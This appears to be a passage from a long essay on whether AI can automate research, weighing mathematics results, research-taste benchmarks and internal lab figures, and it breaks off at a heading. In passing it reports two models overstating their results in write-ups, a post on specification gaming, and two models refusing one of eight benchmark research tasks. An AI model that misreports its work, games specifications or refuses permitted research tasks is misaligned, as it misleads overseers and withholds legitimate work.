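Mathematics is a hard test for premise 3, because AI went from winning competition medals to solving some of the field's most famous problems in little more than a year. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found in December 2026 that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof, found with internal Claude models, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. According to *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026), the formal version is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

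djbinder found that only a fifth of AI results on the top 300 problems were counterexamples, which can be found by searching through many cases, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field. The trick and two papers based on it appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two unrelated problems. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative".

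These results are strong evidence against the idea that AI can't solve problems that take people a very long time. METR's scale doesn't cover the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody can time an expert on a problem that experts failed to solve for more than 160 years. On average, each of the October results took only about as much compute as three hours of use of an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscription. At least when a program can check the answer, the time people have spent on a problem is a poor guide to how much compute AI needs to solve it.

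The proofs also required AI systems to choose small problems, since a long proof involves many decisions about which intermediate statement to try next. The systems evidently make these choices well enough when the finished proof shows whether they worked. This suggests that the obstacle in premise 3 is a lack of feedback on which problems matter, rather than a general inability to choose.

But people had selected the problems. A ranking by mentions in papers reflects decades of mathematicians' opinions about what matters, and OpenAI gave its model the list of 4,000. Even the Erdős problems needed human work first. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that some were ambiguous, and that the curator of a website that collects them had to work out the most sensible version of each. Epoch AI also relied on mathematicians to rank the significance of the open problems in its benchmark, according to its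 *About FrontierMath*. None of this shows whether AI would have picked the same problems, or better ones.

Many mathematicians also deny that solving famous problems is the goal. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, September 2026) contains a declaration signed by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The signatories accept that AI can solve major problems, but call problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight, which other mathematicians then simplified, connected to earlier ideas and taught. The signatories fear that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

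In terms of the formula, their worry is about W, because a proof that nobody studies leads to little further work. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that people who understood the clever ideas in all 372 papers could use them for many new things, some of them practical. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that standards of understanding have changed before. Mathematicians already accept computer-assisted proofs, and some human proofs are too long for any one person to absorb. AI models might also study and extend each other's proofs without waiting for people. Whether people or AI models do the further work, a program that checks proofs can't measure how fruitful a proof will be, so even mathematics has no quick way to score how well a problem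 was chosen.

The Princeton mathematician Mark Braverman goes further in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026). He argues that most theorems have no direct practical use, so their importance comes from the value people assign to them. In his view, AI can help explore and evaluate questions, but it can't decide what matters to people. If he is right, better training won't let AI take over the choice of mathematical problems, because that choice depends on what people value rather than on skill.

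In AI research, a method that halves the cost of training a model is valuable to a developer whether or not anyone finds it interesting. The choice of problem should therefore be easier to score than in pure mathematics, although each test uses far more compute than checking a proof. People may think automated AI research is closer than it is because AI has succeeded in mathematics, where proofs are so easy to check, or further away than it is because of the arguments about value in mathematics.

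People could also go on choosing problems while AI solves them. Suppose choosing takes 10% of the time on a project and solving takes 90%. If AI makes solving ten times faster, the project takes 19% of its original time, a speed-up of about five times. However fast solving becomes, the total speed-up can't exceed ten times unless choosing gets faster too. Weak problem-finding therefore limits how much AI can speed up research, but that limit may be well above the present pace.

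In mathematics, people may have to supply new problems sooner than they expected. If AI kept resolving 32 problems every six months, the other 68 in djbinder's top 100 would last about 13 months, though they may last longer because they are probably harder. But people built up that list over generations, and most other fields have no similar stock of clearly stated, widely valued and easily checked problems.

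### Why each advance takes more research

A better-known reason to expect slower progress is that discoveries get harder to make. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the effective number of researchers working on it. The economists found that research productivity fell sharply in almost every case they examined. Sustaining Moore's law, the doubling of computer chip density, came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

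The working-paper version, by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), reports that research effort in the US economy had grown 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. The table gives some of its other estimates.

| Field | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | Years to fall by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 13 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 |
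| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% | 7 to 11 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 |
| Sales of US public companies | three decades | −11.1% | 6 |

There are exceptions. On one of two measures, cotton research became more productive, and cancer research did so for about a decade after 1975, then became less productive. An "idea" here also means a constant percentage improvement, so measured research productivity falls in a field that keeps making equal absolute improvements, because each one is a smaller percentage improvement than the last.

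Bloom and colleagues describe the pattern with the equation

g = α × A^(−β) × S

where g is the growth rate of the technology, A is its current level, S is research effort, and α and β are constants. The larger β is, the faster returns diminish as the technology improves. To keep growth steady, effort has to grow at β times the growth rate. They estimate β at 0.2 for chips, whose density grew 35% a year, so research effort had to grow about 7% a year. For the whole economy β is 3.4, which means much steeper diminishing returns. Chip research needed so many more people mainly because chips improved so quickly.

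Choosing problems badly would lower α in the equation. If AI researchers choose problems half as well as human researchers, their α is half as large, and they need twice the effort for the same progress at every stage. Better training could remove that penalty, but not diminishing returns, which affect people and AI alike because a field's problems get harder as the easy ones run out. Even a researcher who always chose the best problem available would slow down. The 18-fold increase in chip researchers is therefore no evidence that AI chooses problems badly.

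The data can't fully separate the two causes. Bloom and colleagues mention that established companies may have shifted towards defensive research, which protects their market position. Such a shift would change which problems people choose, and it would lower measured productivity even if good ideas were as easy to find as before.

Falling returns don't have to slow progress either. The essay *Draft for comment* argues that growth can continue as long as research effort rises fast enough, and that readers often misunderstand the paper on this point. For the US economy, effort has to double every 13 years. AI could add research labour much faster than that. If it increased research work tenfold but chose problems half as well, effective effort would still rise fivefold, provided the extra researchers had enough compute to run their experiments.

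## What tests of research judgement show

How much AI can speed up research depends partly on how well it chooses questions and experiments. The LessWrong post *TastyBench* divides this skill into strategic taste, which is choosing the right problem, and tactical taste, which is finding a good way to solve it. In tests during 2026, the best models beat experts at tactical choices when every experiment quickly produced a score. They did much worse when they had to work out for themselves what counted as a good answer.

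### Choosing experiments for a set goal

The strongest result for AI comes from TasteVal, for which Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight problems in AI research. They keep these problems secret so that no model can train on them, but they published another that they had decided not to use. Its goal is to choose 500 million tokens of training text from about five billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. A fixed program trains a small model on the chosen text, and the score depends on how well that model predicts clean text in each language. A researcher might test how strictly to filter out spam, or how often to repeat the small amount of Zulu text.

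Jaffe and Sherburn split the work between two agents to separate judgement from programming skill. The model under test describes an experiment in words. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the results. The first model then decides what to try next. An attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or five days, whichever comes first.

The models were compared with 24 researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The researchers spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field, then worked with the same coding agent and budgets as the models, but without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. Each task had three expert attempts on average. A model's efficiency is the compute the best expert attempt needed to reach a given score, divided by the compute the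 model needed to reach it.

| AI model | Efficiency relative to the best expert | 95% interval | Rough equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.14 | The expert matches the model's 40-hour result in 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 | The expert matches the model's 40-hour result in 34 hours |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.68 | 0.76 to 3.81 | The model matches the expert's 40-hour result in 24 hours |
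| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 | The model matches the expert's 40-hour result in 17 hours |

The intervals are wide because a model's efficiency often differed by orders of magnitude between tasks. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight tasks, so their figures cover seven.

Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than the figure for any single model. Until December 2025, the best models' efficiency doubled about every 14 months. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), slightly faster than METR's time horizons have. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including chip time, while an expert's attempt cost $9,123, including pay.

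On problems like these, research progress per unit of experimental compute has risen quickly, which is evidence against a general decline in how much progress research compute yields. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems that fit on one chip and have a reliable score, usually available within ten minutes. They rated their tasks at 7.5 on METR's messiness scale, a score roughly twice the average for METR's original tasks but below that of a good research paper.

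### Faster results and better results

A model's efficiency can rise much faster than the quality of its results. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final scores, regardless of compute, on a scale from 0 for a deliberately weak solution to 1 for the best expert's. The best models' scores doubled every 14.6 months from 2023 to 2026 (95% interval 8.4 to 29.8), with no significant speed-up after December 2025.

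The two rates are compatible because later experiments usually add less than earlier ones. Suppose an expert's score reaches 0.9 after 10 hours of chip time and rises to 1 by hour 40. A model that always scores 0.1 higher for the same chip time reaches 1 after 10 hours. It is four times as efficient as the expert, but its score at hour 40 is only 10% higher.

Efficiency matters more to a laboratory that wants to reach a known standard sooner, while the final score matters more to one that wants a result nobody has reached. Newer models are better at using a long budget, since 43% of Fable 5.1's attempts still improved after the first 30 hours, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. They might also do better with more money for thinking. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments, its efficiency rose by 38% and its total cost by 53%, though the efficiency gain could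 be due to chance.

A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it, but models have improved more slowly at prediction. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 TasteVal experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier experiments in the same attempt. Even a perfect predictor would make some errors, because the same experiment gives slightly different results each time. The best models have closed about half the gap between that minimum error and the error from guessing that each score will match the previous one. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of the gap by about October 2030.

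### Coming up with something new

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in the models' work. They had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and sort 540 final submissions by originality. The lowest category was tuning a known recipe, and the highest was inventing a component not found in the literature. None of the submissions reached the highest category, nor did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts.

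But the experts invented nothing either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined published components and 8% changed the structure of a component. TasteVal therefore gives no evidence that people are more inventive than models. A good solution to a 40-hour problem may not need an invention.

Newer models seem more original. Before GPT-5.6 Sol, no model changed the structure of a published component in more than one of its 30 sampled submissions. The LessWrong post *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar difference in a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible. Fable added new ideas to the leading solution, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 started from an older one and gained most of their speed by shortening the training schedule.

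Prime Intellect, an AI company, wondered whether agents lacked new ideas because they focused too much on other people's solutions, so it ran another optimisation experiment in which the agents had no internet access. The models differed greatly in which experiments they chose and how they interpreted noisy results, but none produced a fundamentally new method.

Epoch AI's test is the most direct attempt to measure invention. In it, Owen and Bye compared models' results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a human-devised method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Among models that did not already know of the method, GPT-5.6 Sol did best, achieving 15% of the method's gain. Claude Fable 5 achieved only 2%, and both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so their scores are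 little evidence of whether they could have invented it. They still fell short of the full gain, which suggests that getting a known idea to work well is a substantial part of the task.

Owen and Bye compared the models with one method that had already succeeded, so the 15% doesn't show how the models compare with a typical researcher. Most researchers who set out to improve a training method don't produce anything as good, and a fair human baseline would include their failures. One method is also too small a sample to estimate how often models can invent something useful. The result does show that two strong models failed to match a recent human advance.

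### Answering an open question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a question but no score to improve. The questions came from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of tokens and separate credits for chips to write its own paper on each question. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

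One question was whether developers can separate, measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its parameters. The other was how to build an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. The alarm should go off when new data differ enough from the old to lower the model's accuracy.

The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments on rented chips and did all the engineering, except for fixing one bug in the software that ran them. Both reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas, and each noted a few interesting minor findings. But they rejected both papers, scoring the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6.

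The agents went wrong mainly in how they responded to early results. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the first agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. The second ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, using small experiments and artificial changes to the data. It then argued that no alarm of the required kind could exist. The reviewer Viet Nguyen called this "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts.

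Both agents also had access to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision. In response, they narrowed their claims and added caveats, but neither started again with a new approach. Both finished with more than half their token budget unused. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the agent instead spent its entire $3,000 budget in just over two days. It still ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new.

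Two questions are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. They had also spent months developing their own answers, which may have made them harder to please. Peer review is also noisy. NeurIPS has twice had two committees judge the same papers, and the results imply that a second committee would reject about half of the papers the first accepted. But the scores of 1 and 2 were not borderline, and the reviewers were confident in their verdicts.

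Some features of the experiment made success harder. The agents had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing worth publishing, and a software fault erased part of their context five times in one run and 14 times in the other. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. Nobody tested what people new to these questions could do in six days, but lack of time can't explain why the Opus agents stopped exploring so early.

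The experiment also left out Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. That restriction may also partly explain its 2% score on Epoch AI's task.

### Proposing and judging research

METR's November 2026 update came closer to testing problem-finding. Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers then scored. A model has to decide what is worth measuring to do this well, although METR had already decided that the model should produce an evaluation. According to Newsroom America, METR employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

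Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports a more favourable rating from METR on the same task. METR placed newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". This can be consistent with the less favourable finding if a design can meet METR's minimum standard without being one its staff would use. In METR's other judgement task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

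Such comparisons depend on whether people agree about what is good. Anthropic tested this with TASTE, a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6 and rated by experienced researchers. The task is to pick the proposal in each pair that the researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time, and models did worse.

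According to a reply to a comment on *TASTE*, the researchers discussed and revised their ratings while the models judged alone, and human agreement was better than chance only after the discussion. The 77% therefore measures what researchers can agree on after talking, a harder standard than one person's first opinion. If experts working separately agree no more often than chance, a model's failure to match them is weak evidence of poor judgement.

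Research judgement can be tested without asking for opinions, by checking proposals against later events. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six models the literature up to 2025 in four fields and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models picked similar broad directions to the researchers but were far behind them in concrete approaches. This test rewards predicting what other researchers will do, so a brilliant proposal that nobody else thought of would count as a miss. A single human researcher might also do badly, because the comparison is with the combined output of a whole field.

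*LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, which describes the method behind TastyBench, started from 200 papers published in early 2024 and ranked them by how quickly they gained citations. This measure favours improvements that other researchers can quickly reuse, such as more efficient algorithms, over work whose value takes years to appear.

The most favourable result for AI in this group is second-hand. According to the blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, Anthropic took real research sessions and compared the next step a model proposed with the one the human researcher proposed. Claude Opus 4.7's step was judged better in 50% of cases, and Claude Mythos's in 60%. This tests only tactical judgement, since the researcher had already chosen the project. A step the judge prefers also may not lead to a better result.

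### Why the same model does well on one test and badly on another

Differences between models explain some of the disagreement among these results, but not the sharpest contrast. Opus 4.8 was nearly as efficient as the best experts in TasteVal, but it also wrote the two rejected papers for Kirgis and colleagues. Its TasteVal result did not depend on handing the programming to a second agent. When Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do everything itself, its efficiency was 0.80, almost the same as before.

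The two tests differ most in their feedback. In TasteVal, a model that draws the wrong conclusion from one experiment soon sees its score stall and can try something else. An agent working on an open question may abandon its best idea after a badly designed experiment and never discover the mistake.

TasteVal also has some evidence of this weakness. The strongest experts began by measuring how much their results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time. These habits did little harm on problems with a clean score, but similar habits ruined the papers that Kirgis and colleagues commissioned.

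Jaffe and Sherburn measured part of the effect by hiding the score on four of their tasks. Models received a looser description of the goal and had to build their own tests of progress. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. The experts in the comparison could still see their scores, so these results overstate how far models would fall behind people working under the same conditions. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant.

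If hiding the score halves efficiency, and efficiency doubles every three months, the loss equals only about three months of progress. But the versions with a hidden score still had a score, and the description gave models a fair idea of what it rewarded. Opus 5.0 often found public data that resembled the hidden test. The agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues had to decide what evidence would answer the question, a step that no version of TasteVal includes.

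Premise 3 contrasts finding problems with solving given ones, but its account of the obstacle seems too narrow, because agents failed on two questions that experts had chosen for them. Agents appear to struggle whenever they have to decide what would count as success. That includes finding problems, but also much of the work on problems that someone else has chosen. The main evidence for this, however, is two rejected papers.

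### Whether the gap is closing

The gap in choosing experiments has closed faster than general benchmark scores have risen. Jaffe and Sherburn compared TasteVal with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks. Efficiency doubled with every 15.7 points that models gained on the index before December 2025, and with every 4.6 points since then.

Hiding the score didn't clearly change the rate of improvement between models. Opus 5.0 kept 49% of its efficiency and the older Opus 4.5 kept 40%, so the newer model lost no more than the older one. Kwa and colleagues found a similar pattern for messy software tasks. But the hidden-score comparison covers only two models and four tasks, so its estimates are very uncertain. The interval for Opus 5.0 runs from 19% to 104%.

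Other measures give less reason to expect a rapid catch-up. Final scores in TasteVal have not accelerated, and predictions of experimental results are improving gradually. In tests by Hong and colleagues, the leading models in October 2026 averaged 65% on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, which include planning research projects. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

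There is no usable trend for open questions. Kirgis and colleagues found that Opus 4.8 wrote better papers when it reasoned at length than when it didn't reason at all, but both versions failed in the same ways. Each review took an expert days, which limited the study to two papers. Matt Putz of METR expects it to remain hard to establish trends on tasks that aren't scored automatically.

That gap in the evidence has a large effect on forecasts. Jaffe and Sherburn put their rate of improvement into the AI Futures Model, a published forecasting model of AI progress. In some of the model's simulations, better research judgement is enough to make each doubling of AI's contribution to research arrive sooner than the last. Using their rate raised the share of simulations where this happens from 51% to 88%. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation, because it assumes that models improve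 at choosing problems as fast as they improve at choosing experiments. METR's ratings of evaluation designs come closest to testing that assumption, but two verbal ratings a year apart aren't enough to calculate a rate.

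## How AI performs on real research work inside the laboratories

The tests of research judgement used tasks written or chosen for testing. AI companies also keep records of the work their researchers give to agents, which includes vague requests, old code and dead ends. If premise 4 is correct and benchmarks overstate progress on research, agents should do worse on this work than their benchmark scores suggest. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released figures on such work in autumn 2026.

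### OpenAI's record of delegated tasks

OpenAI has released the most detail. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company uses an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. The company groups these tasks by the estimated time a person would need. A second report with the same title followed in November.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents' success rate without help on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents therefore succeeded more often on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March.

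That is fast progress, but performance is still low compared with benchmark results. The best models can finish tasks on METR's suite that would take a person about a working week, while OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the tasks that would take a researcher an afternoon.

The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs trained models. Premise 4 doesn't obviously predict this. An inference coding task is already defined, and tests can usually show whether the new code is fast and correct, so it resembles a benchmark problem more than a choice of research direction. Perhaps agents fail because the code is large and full of unwritten conventions. If so, part of the gap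 between benchmarks and real work comes from unfamiliarity with the project, which better documentation or memory could reduce without improving research judgement.

OpenAI counts only tasks for which it can find a clear outcome, which probably makes the agents look more successful than they are. A session that ends in a working script is easy to classify, but one spent deciding whether an idea is worth another month of work may have no clear outcome. OpenAI's figures share some of the benchmark bias towards checkable tasks described in premise 4, so they are good evidence about ordinary research engineering but weak evidence about open-ended research.

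### What people still contribute

In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed. The success rate with help allowed was therefore more than double the rate without help.

Human help also explains how OpenAI could announce in the same report that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. Under premise 3, that skill should arrive late.

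So far researchers delegate little high-level planning to AI. OpenAI classified its agents' output tokens by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning remained a "minimal fraction" of the total.

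Token counts are a poor measure of planning, though. A decision to cancel a project fits in one sentence, while the code for a single experiment may take thousands of tokens. Researchers may also keep the planning for themselves because they enjoy it or have to answer for the result. The small share of tokens spent on planning reflects what people ask agents to do, and agents may be capable of more.

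The interviews in the November report are more direct evidence. Researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", meaning large amounts of careless output. They said that people had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra discussed in the interviews. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in coming up with ideas.

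If Codex contributed ideas that shaped a leading model, AI has begun to do some of the work that, under premise 3, it will learn late. We can't tell from the interviews how much it contributed. "Helped generate" could mean that Codex proposed an idea nobody had considered, or that it ran an analysis from which a person got the idea.

### Spending on agents

By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of agent output a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. In October the median was $2,400. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen. OpenAI's own cost is probably lower.

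Agents also ran for longer. In mid-August the research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, and by October the average was 5.7 agent days per researcher. Median spending quadrupled in about two months, while running time less than doubled. This suggests that an hour of agent work became more expensive, although comparing a median with an average is risky. Finished tasks may not have become more expensive, because an agent may have got more done in an hour by October than in August. Testing premise 2 on this data would require figures for spending on successful and failed tasks of each length.

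Researchers seem to value the agents highly. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If a team with 60% of its people plus agents gets as much done as the full team without them, the agents make each remaining person about 1.7 times as productive. But respondents were guessing about a trade they didn't have to make, and people can misjudge how much a tool helps them.

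Other signs of faster work have the same weakness. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's compute had also grown significantly. OpenAI doesn't expect the overall pace of research to rise as fast as these figures. As agents take over more of the work, the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

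### A rough horizon from two lengths of task

OpenAI's figures for two bands of task length are enough to estimate a time horizon with METR's curve. The estimate is only illustrative and is not one of OpenAI's results. It assumes that every task's length is the geometric midpoint of its band, which is 2.8 hours for the shorter band and 5.7 hours for the longer one.

On METR's curve, the odds of success equal (h/t)^β, where t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness. In March the odds were 0.30 (0.23/0.77) at 2.8 hours and 0.15 (0.13/0.87) at 5.7 hours. Doubling the length halved the odds, so β was about 1 and the 50% horizon was about 0.85 hours (2.8 × 0.30). In October the odds at the same lengths were 0.85 and 0.54. Doubling the length divided the odds by only 1.6, so β had fallen to 0.66.

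| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success at 2.8 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success at 5.7 hours | 13% | 35% |
| β | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| 50% horizon | 0.85 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is slower than the recent 3.6 months on METR's tasks but faster than METR's original seven months. The 80% horizon hardly grew, and at that rate it would take about a year and a half to double. Agents' success rate doubled in one band and nearly tripled in the other, so the 80% figure alone can understate how much more reliable they became.

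The 80% horizon, about 15 minutes, is very fragile because the data cover only tasks of two hours or more. If agents had completed 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the horizon would be 24 minutes, and if they had completed 37%, it would be under 10 minutes. Better results on long tasks can therefore lower the 80% horizon on METR's curve.

The October estimate of the 50% horizon is much more stable, staying between 2.1 and 2.3 hours in both cases. But March's success rates were so low that its 50% horizon also lies outside the data. Changing March's 13% success rate by two percentage points in either direction gives a doubling time from 3.6 to 7 months. That range includes METR's recent and original trends, so these figures can't show whether progress on OpenAI's real work is slower than progress on benchmarks.

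### Google's and Anthropic's figures

Google released data on internal research tasks with the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, a document describing the model's abilities and risks. The technology writer Ramez Naam compares this data with OpenAI's in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). His ratios imply an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 12 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI estimate is close to the illustration's 16 minutes, given how fragile that figure is.

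Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes an index of how much of the company's research and development AI performs. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI was involved. A separate Claude evaluator then rated each kind of task on a scale that Epoch AI had proposed, from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

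AI "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a broad instruction while people supervise, which is one step below full autonomy. In August 2026 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. These percentages weight tasks by the time people would spend on them, so a ten-hour task counts ten times as much as a one-hour task.

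The index rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, but it counts a task only once the evaluator rates it as "led by AI". If Claude's share of the work on a kind of task grows from 45% to 55%, and the evaluator then moves that task from "collaboration" to "led by AI", the index goes from counting none of it to counting all of it. A modest improvement across many tasks already close to this threshold could therefore produce a large jump. Claude could also become much more useful on tasks that stay below the threshold without changing the 26%.

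Claude also helps to grade its own part in the work. A lenient evaluator would inflate the 26% figure, but leniency would be a weaker explanation for the growth since February if the same evaluator applied the same standard to both months. Outsiders have little chance to check these results. When METR examined Anthropic's internal data for a separate report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic plans to place independent evaluators inside the company to monitor measures like this one.

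The three companies' figures answer different questions.

| Company | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 46% and 35% in October | How often agents finish delegated tasks of a given length without help |
| Google | About 9 minutes, derived from Naam's ratio | The task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time |
| Anthropic | 26% in August | The share of AI research and development work that Claude leads under supervision |

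Such measures can rank laboratories in opposite orders, as a hypothetical example shows. One laboratory delegates 10% of its work, all of it easy, and its agents succeed 90% of the time. Another delegates 60% of its work, and its agents succeed 45% of the time. The first laboratory scores twice as high on OpenAI's measure, but its agents complete only 9% of its total work, compared with 27% at the second. The reported figures of 46% for OpenAI and 26% for Anthropic therefore don't establish that OpenAI's agents are better or that OpenAI has automated more of its research.

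### Naam's case against the benchmark charts

Naam argues that charts like METR's badly mislead people about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving, because automatic scoring favours tidy tasks (premise 4). Naam therefore prefers the companies' internal data where it exists, and compares it with three time horizons drawn from benchmarks or forecasts, all at 80% success.

METR hasn't measured every model that the companies use, so two of the comparisons estimate a model's METR horizon from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The third uses the original version of *AI 2027*, an influential scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years.

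| Source of the 80% horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| ECI score of the matching model | 33 | 41 |
| ECI frontier on 1 September 2026 | 133 | 177 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |

The frontier estimate is 26.7 hours, compared with minutes on the companies' real work. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario or the benchmark trend would predict, so the gap is widening.

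A constant factor of 33 would put real work only about five doublings behind benchmarks, or 18 months at the recent pace. Progress on real work is slower than on benchmarks only if the factor is growing, as Naam claims it is.

That claim depends heavily on the choice of 80%. Over seven months, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows by a factor of 3.9. In the illustration above, OpenAI's 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 and its 80% horizon by only 1.3, so the gap grew by about half at 50% success and tripled at 80%. The tripling depends on an 80% figure that would be about 50% higher if agents had done two percentage points worse on the longer tasks.

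An 80% success rate is also a strict standard for work that people check. Suppose a researcher needs 20 minutes to describe a three-hour task to an agent and check the result, and does the task by hand if the agent fails. Delegating then saves an average of 21 minutes at March's 23% success rate and 63 minutes at October's 46%. The time saved tripled, while the estimated 80% horizon rose by three minutes over the same period.

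The calculation assumes that the researcher notices every failure, which is optimistic. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts from the large collection of AI-written mathematics it had released the day before, because a sign error undermined an argument and other work that relied on it. It revised another fourteen the same day. Where mistakes take days to find, a researcher would want much better odds than 46% before delegating, and Naam's stricter standard makes more sense.

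### How much of the gap the objections explain

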